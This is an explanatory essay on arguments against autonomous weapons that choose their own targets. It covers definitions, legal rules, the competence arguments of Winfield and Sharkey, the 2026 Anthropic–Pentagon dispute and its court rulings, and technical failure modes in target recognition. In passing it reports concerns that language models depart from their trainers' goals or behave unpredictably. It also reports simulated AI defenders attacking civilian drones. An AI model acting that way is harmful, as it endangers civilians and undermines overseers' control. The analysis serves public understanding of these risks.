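# Arguments Against Autonomous Lethal Robots That Choose Their Own Targets

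## Which robots the objection is about

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons also move about and sense their surroundings, on land, at sea or in the air. These armed autonomous robots have met the most determined opposition. The best-known objection is that robots lack the abilities needed to decide whom to shoot. Other objections would hold even against a robot that chose its targets well. Some military lawyers and roboticists, however, think commanders can use such weapons lawfully, and a few expect robots to kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do.

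Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he began warning about these weapons in the Guardian in 2007 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he chairs. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not yet opened treaty negotiations, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

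### Selecting and attacking

The objection is about weapons that select a target and attack it (military texts say "engage") with no person stepping in between activation and strike. Torpedoes steer themselves, missiles correct their course, and a drone that loses its radio link may fly itself home, but these abilities alone don't make a weapon autonomous in the disputed sense. The US Department of Defense based its definition on selecting and attacking targets in 2012. Sari (2026) compares the department's current directive, from January 2023, with the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that watches over the laws of war, and the two agree on the essentials.

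The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes in general terms how these weapons work. Designers store a "target profile" in the weapon, which is a general description of the kind of thing to attack, such as its shape, heat pattern, radar signal, or speed and direction of travel. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors measure the surroundings, and a match with the profile triggers the strike. The person who activated it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person it will hit, or exactly when and where. A weapon with a crude sensor and a crude profile meets the definition even if it uses no artificial intelligence.

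Definitions of autonomous weapons can be too narrow or too broad. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that no machine was likely to meet that standard soon, so a British promise not to use autonomous weapons had little practical effect. A bill in the US Congress defines them too broadly, as weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the "or" means that the bill covers a missile that only homes in on a target an officer has picked.

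The nearest thing to an international settlement is a text that 128 countries agreed on in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It characterises the weapon by three verbs, "identify, select, and engage". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, had argued in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the first verb adds nothing, because identifying things is part of selecting among them, and he seems right. An understanding that the chair of the talks put on record is more useful for sorting cases. It makes the test what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last session.

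People in the field also classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody intervenes. Only having a human in the loop keeps a weapon outside the definition because, as Crootof explains, a person who merely refrains from using a veto has not selected a target.

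### Hard cases

A technician drives a bomb-disposal robot by watching its camera feed and using a set of controls. If someone bolted a gun to it, the technician would still choose the target and fire, so the robot would perform neither of the two functions, even if it looked like the robots in films.

A cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates does not choose its own target, though it may fly for hundreds of kilometres with nobody steering. Planners chose the spot before launch, and the missile will strike it whatever is there by then. For this reason, the ICRC leaves autonomy in navigation out of its definition of autonomous weapons.

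A drone can be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on another, even with the same airframe and explosive. If an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the drone finishes the attack alone, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the vehicle. The UN chair extended the same treatment to a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the operator instead orders the drone to search a valley for an hour and attack any tank, it is an autonomous weapon. Although the operator has fixed the type of target, the area and the time, the machine decides which object in the valley is a tank and which tank to hit.

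Anti-radiation missiles home in on the signals that radars emit, and whether they choose their own targets depends on how a crew uses them. If the crew has found a particular enemy radar and fires at it, people have selected the target. The Israeli Harpy can select a target itself, in quite a simple way. According to Sari, a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It then circles, scans for emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

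Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch fall between these cases. The Pentagon classifies them as "semi-autonomous" as long as tactics make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the intended targets in view. Crootof thinks this blurs the line, and she quotes the arms-control scholar Mark Gubrud, who called it "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". It is hard to say how specific a person's choice must be before it counts as a choice of target. Crootof illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner, which its owner can either point at a stain or set loose in a room to find the dirt. Only the second use resembles an autonomous weapon.

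The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against missiles, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. It tracks incoming objects, checks whether each is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed falls within set limits, and then fires unless someone overrides it. Under the Aegis combat system it can run in several modes, including one in which a person controls every decision to fire and another, meant for an incapacitated crew, in which the system defends the ship alone. The classification depends on what a weapon can do, so the Phalanx counts as autonomous even when a person controls every decision to fire. Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job against rockets, but Crootof classes it as semi-autonomous because it needs an operator's permission to launch. She concedes that this approval starts to look like a rubber stamp when the operator has only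 seconds to give it.

Accounts differ on whether sentry guns on the border between the two Koreas can fire on their own. Richard Moyes, who coordinates the Stop Killer Robots coalition, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that guns there could target people autonomously, though nobody used them in that mode. In 2010, a spokesman for the manufacturer of one such gun had denied that it could fire automatically at all. If the gun does have an autonomous mode, the objection applies to it even if nobody uses that mode.

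Experts disagree about whether landmines are autonomous weapons. A mine attacks whoever steps on it, with no human decision at that moment, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Crootof calls them merely automated, because a mine reacts to a trigger and draws no conclusion from information. She would count a mine as autonomous if it computed whether a child or a tank had pressed the plate. She admits that this boundary may look arbitrary. It is also an odd boundary to use when asking who should be shooting at whom, because it exempts mines, which are the least able to tell targets apart.

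The last case is software that proposes targets to an officer. It has no weapon attached, and the officer has to act before anyone is harmed, so both the ICRC and Sari treat it as a separate subject, "decision support". Excluding it makes sense as a matter of definition but is less reassuring in practice, because an officer who approves every suggestion is only nominally in the loop. Crootof notes that people may trust a computer's conclusion over their own analysis, and that attention drops as one person monitors more systems.

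### Old weapons and robots among people

By the common definition, then, autonomous weapons are decades old. Navies have had Phalanx-type guns since the 1970s, and mines are much older. Crootof argues that because armed forces already use such weapons lawfully and with little criticism, the class as a whole cannot be unlawful by nature, and that governments will not give up equipment that works. This is a strong argument against banning everything within the definition.

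Ship defences are largely outside the dispute, because few opponents want to ban them. Moyes told the Lords that missile-defence systems fit the definition and that crews operate them under effective control. Sharkey separately calls them weapons that "sense and react to military objects" and thinks soldiers need that protection. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. These conditions remove much of the need for judgement, since almost nothing harmless flies at a warship at the speed of a missile.

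Sharkey uses the German MANTIS system, which shoots down mortar shells, to show how the problem changes without these conditions. He doesn't object to that use. But he found in the manufacturer's small print that the system can also work out where a shell came from. A weapon that automatically returned fire would hit that place without anyone checking whether it was in the middle of a village. The sensors and calculations are nearly the same in both uses, but the target changes from a shell in the air to a patch of ground with unknown people on it.

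Sharkey has long distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous" robots by their setting. An automatic robot carries out programmed moves in a structured environment, while an autonomous one operates in an open, unstructured environment. Crootof objects that the same gun would then change category when somebody moved it, which would make a treaty impossible to enforce. She has a point about treaty drafting, but the setting matters more than anything in the hardware when judging a robot's competence, because a machine that works on an empty sea may fail in a market.

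The institutions campaigning against autonomous weapons object to much the same kind. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" is a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed to outlaw any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC complained that the draft text states were negotiating in Geneva contained neither rule.

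### The rules of war

To argue about whether a robot can decide competently, people need a standard for a competent decision. Most writers take theirs from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and four of its ideas recur. The content of the rules is fairly settled, but lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make any of the assessments they require.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. A uniform or a gun helps identify a fighter but is not conclusive. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the case of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them for private gain remains protected, but one who means to supply the enemy is a lawful target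 while the act lasts. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be presumed a civilian when there is doubt. An object's status can also depend on how it is used. A battle tank is a military object by nature, but a bus is one only while it carries troops.

*Hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", describes fighters whom nobody may attack because they have surrendered, been captured, or become defenceless through wounds or sickness. There is no single agreed signal of surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, sometimes by making a movement that looks like the start of an attack.

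Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but the attack is likely to harm civilians. The expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Commanders have to make this comparison before the attack, using the information they have, and the law gives no formula for weighing lives against advantage. The advantage also changes over time. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the night before an enemy column crosses it and very little a week later.

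The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify their targets and keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Sari, in his Lieber Institute essay, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. Verification concerns a particular object, so an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check that the shape on the sensor is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. A person who picks the target in advance can finish all four tasks before launch. With an autonomous weapon, the last task has to wait until the weapon is on its way, when only the machine can do it.

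## The argument that robots are not competent to decide whom to shoot

In March 2011 a pupil used I'm a Scientist, a website where scientists answer questions from schools, to ask a roboticist whether anyone could build a robot able to fight in wars. He replied that some people saw nothing wrong with putting a gun on a robot, but that he and a number of his colleagues thought it a very bad idea. He wrote that robots were "way too stupid to be given the autonomy" to decide what to shoot and when, and that even the smartest robots that moved about by themselves were "not much smarter than an insect". He said he wouldn't trust a robot as clever as an ant with a gun, and he wasn't sure about one as clever as a chimpanzee.

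The page with this answer gives his name only as "Alan". He is Alan Winfield, then a professor of electronic engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol, who reprinted the answer on his own blog in *Robotics Q&A*. The answer is undated, but Winfield (2011), in *Telling all on I'm a Scientist*, wrote on 31 March that the event had ended a week earlier, and the pupil's follow-up comment mentions the cruise missiles that had just hit Colonel Gaddafi's compound in Libya. According to his profile on the site, *Alan Winfield*, he built swarms of robots that were meant to behave like social insects.

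Winfield's case against the autonomous robot is only that it lacks the ability to decide whom to shoot. He mentioned the problem of who is responsible when a robot shoots the wrong person, but said he would not go into it. He had a separate worry about remote-controlled guns, whose operators see the battle only through a camera.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

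1. Deciding whom to shoot requires the ability to tell fighters from civilians, to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded, and to weigh the harm an attack will do.
2. No current mobile robot can do these things.
3. Nobody should give the decision to kill to something that cannot do them.
4. So nobody should give that decision to a robot.

Winfield did not list the abilities, but the pupil named one when commenting that a robot couldn't judge whether what it "sees" is a civilian or an enemy. The rest come from the laws of war. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premises need quite different kinds of evidence.

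Lawyers and soldiers are the people to ask whether the decision requires all of these abilities. The answer depends on where the robot is. The argument barely applies to ship defences such as the Phalanx, but it applies fully in a town, unless a commander can make some of the judgments beforehand, for instance by establishing that everyone has left the area. Lawyers disagree about how much a commander can judge in advance.

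Engineers can test whether robots have the abilities needed to decide whom to shoot, and the answer can change from year to year. Winfield gave the pupil only a general comparison with insects, but his other answers on the site add some detail. He told one pupil that robots were far behind animals in making sense of what they saw, heard or felt. He told another that nobody could yet build a robot butler to tidy a bedroom, because engineers could make the body but not the "brain".

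A robot with little general intelligence can still be good at a particular task, as one of Winfield's own examples shows. Asked to name the most advanced robot, he picked Boss, a driverless car that in 2007 drove 60 miles around a complex route, obeying the traffic rules and responding to other cars. Boss couldn't have tidied a bedroom either, and presumably it was no more intelligent overall than the other robots of its day, yet it did something no chimpanzee could do. So showing that robots are only as intelligent as insects doesn't show that they can't decide whom to shoot. Critics would have to identify the abilities that decision requires and show that robots lack them.

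Most people find it obvious that it is wrong to give the decision to something incapable of making it. They support this premise by thinking about cases, as Winfield did with the ant, since no experiment can establish it. States have sometimes acted against it by using landmines, which kill without judging anything, but many came to regard this lack of judgment as a reason to ban mines. The website's moderator raised a better challenge under Winfield's answer, remarking that humans with guns make lots of mistakes as well. Requiring a decision-maker to be free of error would rule out soldiers too, while requiring it only to do as well as a soldier would call for a comparison between robots and soldiers, which Winfield didn't offer.

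The conclusion is also narrower than what Winfield wanted. He hoped for international laws against all robots with guns, including remote-controlled ones. A person decides when those fire, so his worry about robots' stupidity was not enough to support such laws, and he also needed his worry about cameras.

### Sharkey's list of missing abilities

Noel Sharkey had been making a more detailed version of the argument for some years. He wrote *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) for the journal of the Red Cross, whose readers include military lawyers, so he organised his case around the legal rules and asked what a robot would need in order to follow each one.

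Sharkey argued that robots lack three things they would need to apply the rule of distinction. One is adequate senses. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might establish that something is a human being, but not much else. Laboratories had systems that could recognise still faces, but he doubted that these would cope with moving people in the confusion of battle or from the air. He noted that British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

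The robot would also need a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. A computer can carry out any procedure specified in enough detail, but the law does not define a civilian that precisely. According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

Even with perfect sensors, a robot would lack what Sharkey called battlefield awareness and common-sense reasoning. His example is the radar-hunting Harpy, which can check whether a signal is friendly but cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

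Robots would also have trouble with proportionality, which Sharkey divided into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the munition and aim that will do the least incidental damage once somebody has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey imagined a strike near a school with 200 children in it, where good software might select a bomb that killed 50 of them instead of all. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. That means weighing the children's lives against a military advantage, and perhaps asking whether the strike will defeat its own purpose by turning the local population against the attackers. Sharkey thought this was a qualitative and subjective decision for accountable commanders with experience of war.

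Some of these points have held up better than others. The point about code assumes that programmers write down the rules a machine follows. Machine-learning systems instead learn categories from labelled examples, so they can recognise a cat without being given a definition. This weakens Sharkey's argument but doesn't refute it, because somebody still has to label the examples, and a picture often doesn't show whether a person is a civilian. A fighter carrying a rifle may look the same as a man carrying one to guard his sheep. The point about sensors has weakened more, since software can now describe a photograph in far greater detail than "this is a human". The school roof and the hard problem of proportionality still seem to be serious obstacles, because better cameras help little in judging what a scene means or what a life is worth.

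Sharkey also disputed claims that these abilities were being developed. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, had written that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Sharkey objected that they cited only one, Ronald Arkin, and that Arkin was researching neither. Arkin had proposed software to govern a robot's use of force, but it would depend on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Sharkey wrote that the software by itself couldn't tell the difference between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

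Sharkey especially criticized the names Arkin gave to parts of his design. One part, called guilt, is a number that goes up whenever a human informs the robot that it has broken a rule. Once the number passes a fixed threshold, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heating at a set temperature, and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He was drawing on advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had told his colleagues to give their routines names like "G0034" and see whether anybody still believed that the program understood anything. This is good advice for anyone assessing whether a robot is competent, but the criticism shows only that Arkin had not yet demonstrated the abilities his names implied, and leaves open whether anyone could.

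### If robots become competent

The argument depends on today's robots not being competent to choose targets, so it no longer applies if robots become competent. Someone who accepts it today could consistently let robots choose their targets in twenty years, if they are competent by then. How much this matters depends on how far off competent robots are.

Winfield thought human-level machine intelligence was hundreds of years away because nobody understood how brains produce intelligence. In his view, faster computers alone wouldn't help, just as a huge pile of Italian marble doesn't make a cathedral without a design. Sharkey allowed that machines might manage some discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that matching humans might be "computationally intractable", meaning that no computer could do the necessary computation in a usable time. He admitted in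 a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

Winfield's forecast already looks much too long. By early 2026 the US military was using a language model for intelligence analysis and operational planning. This makes it risky to base a permanent ban on the claim that machines will never be clever enough, although it doesn't show that a robot on a street corner could recognise a surrender.

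Sharkey had other reasons for wanting an early ban. He argued that an autonomous robot is not a weapon until somebody arms it, so weapons law may not apply while engineers are developing it. Arming it afterwards is fairly simple, as happened with the Predator drone in 2001. He also argued that once one country gained an advantage from such robots, others in danger of losing a war would follow, whether or not the machines could discriminate. This is a sensible argument for acting before the technology is ready, but it is about how governments behave, so somebody could accept all of it and still want the ban to end once robots had passed a suitable test.

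Winfield himself wanted more than competence. When the moderator said she wasn't sure she would be happy even with robots as intelligent as humans having guns, he replied in the comments that it "might be ok" once people had fully accepted robots as conscious moral beings, granted them rights and made them accountable for their actions. He ended with a winking face, so perhaps the remark shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, it sets a much stricter requirement than his answer did, and it raises a different objection, about what sort of being may decide to kill. A robot could overcome the objection about stupidity by recognising every civilian and every surrender, and still not be conscious.

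### The argument returns in 2026

Fifteen years later Anthropic, a company that sold AI to the US military, made a version of the competence argument. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its large language model, Claude, since 2024. Claude is software trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

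He did not object to autonomy as such. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and he granted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted. He would hardly have made that offer if he thought it wrong in principle for a machine to choose whom to kill. Besides reliability, he wanted oversight and guardrails that, he wrote, did not exist yet.

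Winfield had complained that robots were stupid, but nobody in this dispute thought Claude was. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that it had "exquisite capabilities". The problem, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is that language models can depart from their trainers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgements from their training data, and that these risks grow when a model acts with little supervision. Such a model might judge well almost every time and still be unfit to aim a weapon if nobody can predict when it will judge badly. To decide whether it is fit, one would want a measured failure rate in realistic conditions, which comparisons with ants don't provide.

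Amodei's statement contains no such figures. In a January email to the Pentagon, he had attributed the limits to Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", so to some extent the public has to take the company's word. There is reason to give that word some weight, because Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do and refusing was expensive. The company had a military agreement worth up to $200 million, and it told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Hegseth, however, called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling".

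### What the Pentagon wanted and why

In the autumn of 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to call the company a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

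He refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March, under two laws.

The Pentagon's best reason is the one Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, gave in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*: military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Elected governments, unlike their suppliers, are accountable for how they fight. The department also tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so it can reasonably claim that it can judge what the model is fit to do.

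Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, gave further reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might degrade over time, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his later account, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they proposed, he was right to object, since an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. In court, Anthropic countered his technical claims with evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

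Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have argued that Claude could choose targets reliably. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether it could. A government has good reasons to keep that decision to itself, but those reasons don't oblige a company to sell a product for a use it believes the product will fail at. Hegseth also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

### The court rulings

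Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case went on, and on 27 August she ruled for the company again on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She added that the department remained free to pick another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

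The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the government on the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

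Neither court had to decide whether Claude could be trusted to select targets, but the judges in Washington relied on something close to Amodei's premise. At the hearing in May, Katsas said there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They offered this as a reason why the Pentagon might want to stop using Claude, whereas Amodei had used it as a reason to keep Claude from deciding whom to shoot. The majority worried that the model would stop when soldiers needed it, and Amodei worried that it would put soldiers and civilians in danger, but an unpredictable model could do either.

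On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

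## How a robot picks a target and where the process fails

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley at dusk and attack any enemy fighter it finds. A man walks out of a farmhouse carrying something long. Before the drone fires at him, its software has to turn light into an image, find a person in it, classify him and the thing he is carrying, follow him from frame to frame, estimate whether he is a fighter, and compare the resulting score with a threshold. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake tends to affect the decision to fire.

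Systems divide this work in different ways, and one neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers) may do several steps at once. Armed forces publish little about their targeting software, so much of the public evidence on the early steps comes from drones that search for missing people, which use similar cameras and programs. Rescue drones have an easier job because they don't have to determine which side a person is on.

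### Sensing and detecting

The camera gives the software a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point, or pixel. A person a hundred metres below may cover only a few pixels. A program called a detector searches the grid for patterns that resemble the people in its training images, draws a box around each match and gives it a score between 0 and 1. It discards boxes that score below a fixed threshold. Later steps use only the remaining boxes, so they don't account for anyone the detector missed.

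People look different and much smaller from above. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's research, one well-known detector lost half its accuracy when researchers switched from ground-level photographs to drone images, and another lost 30% on a different set of images. Training on aerial images helps, but mainly in conditions similar to those in the images.

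In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how much poor visibility affects the detection of people. They took two collections of rescue photographs shot in clear daylight, altered copies to imitate smoke, dust, rain, glare and fading light, and tested three detectors with quite different designs. They fixed each detector's threshold beforehand, as a rescue team would have to. The detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people in the unaltered photographs. When the researchers cut the light to less than a twentieth of its original level, which they compare to a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anybody in either collection. Dust reduced detection more than smoke did, although both removed almost the same amount of contrast. In one collection, one detector found 39% of people through the heaviest smoke but only 6% through the heaviest dust.

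Altered photographs only imitate bad weather, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested one detector on 300 real images taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them. The images showed city scenes, which differed from the scenes in the detector's training data, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

Misses like these are hard to notice because a detector that finds nobody gives the same output whether the road is empty or full of people. A miss that would leave a hiker undiscovered on a rescue flight can get people killed during an attack, because software that has missed a family standing beside a fighter will put the expected civilian harm at zero. Some conditions cause false alarms instead, and simulated sun glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 in the same 862 photographs.

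Detection also depends on movement and clothing. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed people on a trail from the air. From 117 metres, a standard detector ranked a walking person among its 16 best detections in up to 92% of frames. For a person in earth-coloured clothes who kept still, the figure was between zero and 7.5% across the detectors and clips. This is a bad result for wounded soldiers, who wear such colours and often can't move.

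### Classifying and tracking

The software next labels the object in each box. Typically it scores every label on a list its developers wrote and chooses the one with the highest score. If the list includes "rifle" but not "surveyor's pole", the software may well label a surveyor's pole as a rifle. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that this dependence on categories is unavoidable because every kind of machine learning works by finding patterns or classes.

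Large military objects suit this method. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) judged that existing systems could tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. He added that submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar stations have features that make them comparatively easy to recognise. Each ship also has its own acoustic profile.

Laboratory results can exaggerate how well recognition works. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) used radar images of eleven kinds of object, mostly military vehicles. The training images showed each vehicle from an angle of 17 degrees, and the test images showed the same individual vehicle from 15 degrees. A model could do very well on that test and still fail to recognize another tank of the same type that had a different load on its hull and was half hidden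 behind a barn.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Dusk, dust, a new country, a new season or an enemy's change of uniform can all cause it. The network has learned whatever features happened to separate the categories in its training images, and those features may be useless elsewhere. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons and related systems, calls such software "brittle" because it can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those it was designed for.

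How researchers divide their data can hide the problem. Venkat and Anjali tested a detector on a public collection of thermal images whose published training and test sets share frames from the same stretches of recording. It found 32.7% of people. When they kept whole stretches out of the training data and tested the detector on those, it found 12.3%. They call this comparison exploratory, but the drop is large, and an army that relied on the higher figure would badly overestimate how well its drone would do in a new valley.

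Tracking links the boxes in successive frames by comparing position, movement and appearance, so that the software treats the man by the farmhouse as one man and not as thirty separate detections a second. The links can go wrong when people cross paths or disappear behind something. If two men enter a barn, one of them a fighter, and the other comes out, the software may attach the fighter's track to him. It would then treat him as the fighter, and the robot could kill the wrong man even though the software had classified the fighter correctly.

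### Judging status and intention

Even if the software has correctly detected a man, recognized his rifle and tracked him for ten seconds, it hasn't established that anyone is allowed to attack him. A tank is defined by how it was built, which its shape usually shows, but whether a man is a fighter depends on which group he belongs to, what he has been doing and what he is about to do. A picture may show none of that. A man with a rifle may be guarding his sheep, and a man with a shovel may be going to dig a drain or to bury a mine.

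Some objects raise the same difficulty, such as a bus that is a target only while it carries troops. The ICRC points out that recognising when they are targets depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues", which a general target profile handles poorly.

More training examples help only if somebody can label them correctly. A person labelling a tank can check the picture against a record of which vehicle stood where, but a person labelling a man on a road often has only the same pixels as the network and has to guess. The network then learns to reproduce the guesses. Labellers also disagree with each other. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts datasets that give each image a single label with datasets that record how the labellers' answers were divided. In a single-label dataset, a man whom six out of ten labellers took for a fighter gets the same label as one whom all ten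 did.

A robot can recognise the shape of an object and still misjudge whether it is hostile. In the simulation in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), AI models that could interpret images directed a defence against hostile drones, with birds and harmless civilian drones flying among them. The models attacked at most one bird in 240 games, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more, because these were quadcopters like the hostile ones. The images contained cues that could have separated the two kinds of drone, whereas a photograph of a man with a rifle may contain nothing to show whether he is hostile.

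Sparrow argued that recognising when enemy soldiers are surrendering, by dropping their weapons, leaving cover and putting their hands up, is much harder than picking them out in a scene. The robot has to recognise what people are doing, which is more difficult from the air. *ATRACT* (2026), a project on using drones to help assess casualties, attributes this difficulty to the camera looking down on small figures whose own bodies hide their limbs.

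A robot would have to recognise more than a posture, because the signs of surrender differ between countries and between kinds of military unit. Sparrow concluded that it would have to recognise several intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands, to signal this, and to signal it so plainly that failing to understand would be negligent or unreasonable. Soldiers can also fake surrender. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, troops could raise them whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left, but if it discounted the signal, it would kill people who meant it. Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could never manage all this, since humans can, but he expected it to stay difficult for perhaps several decades.

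Researchers have had some success in getting software to recognise gestures. Perera, Law and Chahl (2019), in *UAV-GESTURE*, filmed 13 signals used to direct aircraft and helicopters, and their software recognised them with 91.9% accuracy. Liu and Szirányi reported about 99% in 2021 for ten gestures and movements in a system meant for rescue drones. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gives good reason to distrust that figure. All the recordings came from six people, and Liu and Szirányi seem to have split individual frames at random, which would put the same six people in both the training and the test data.

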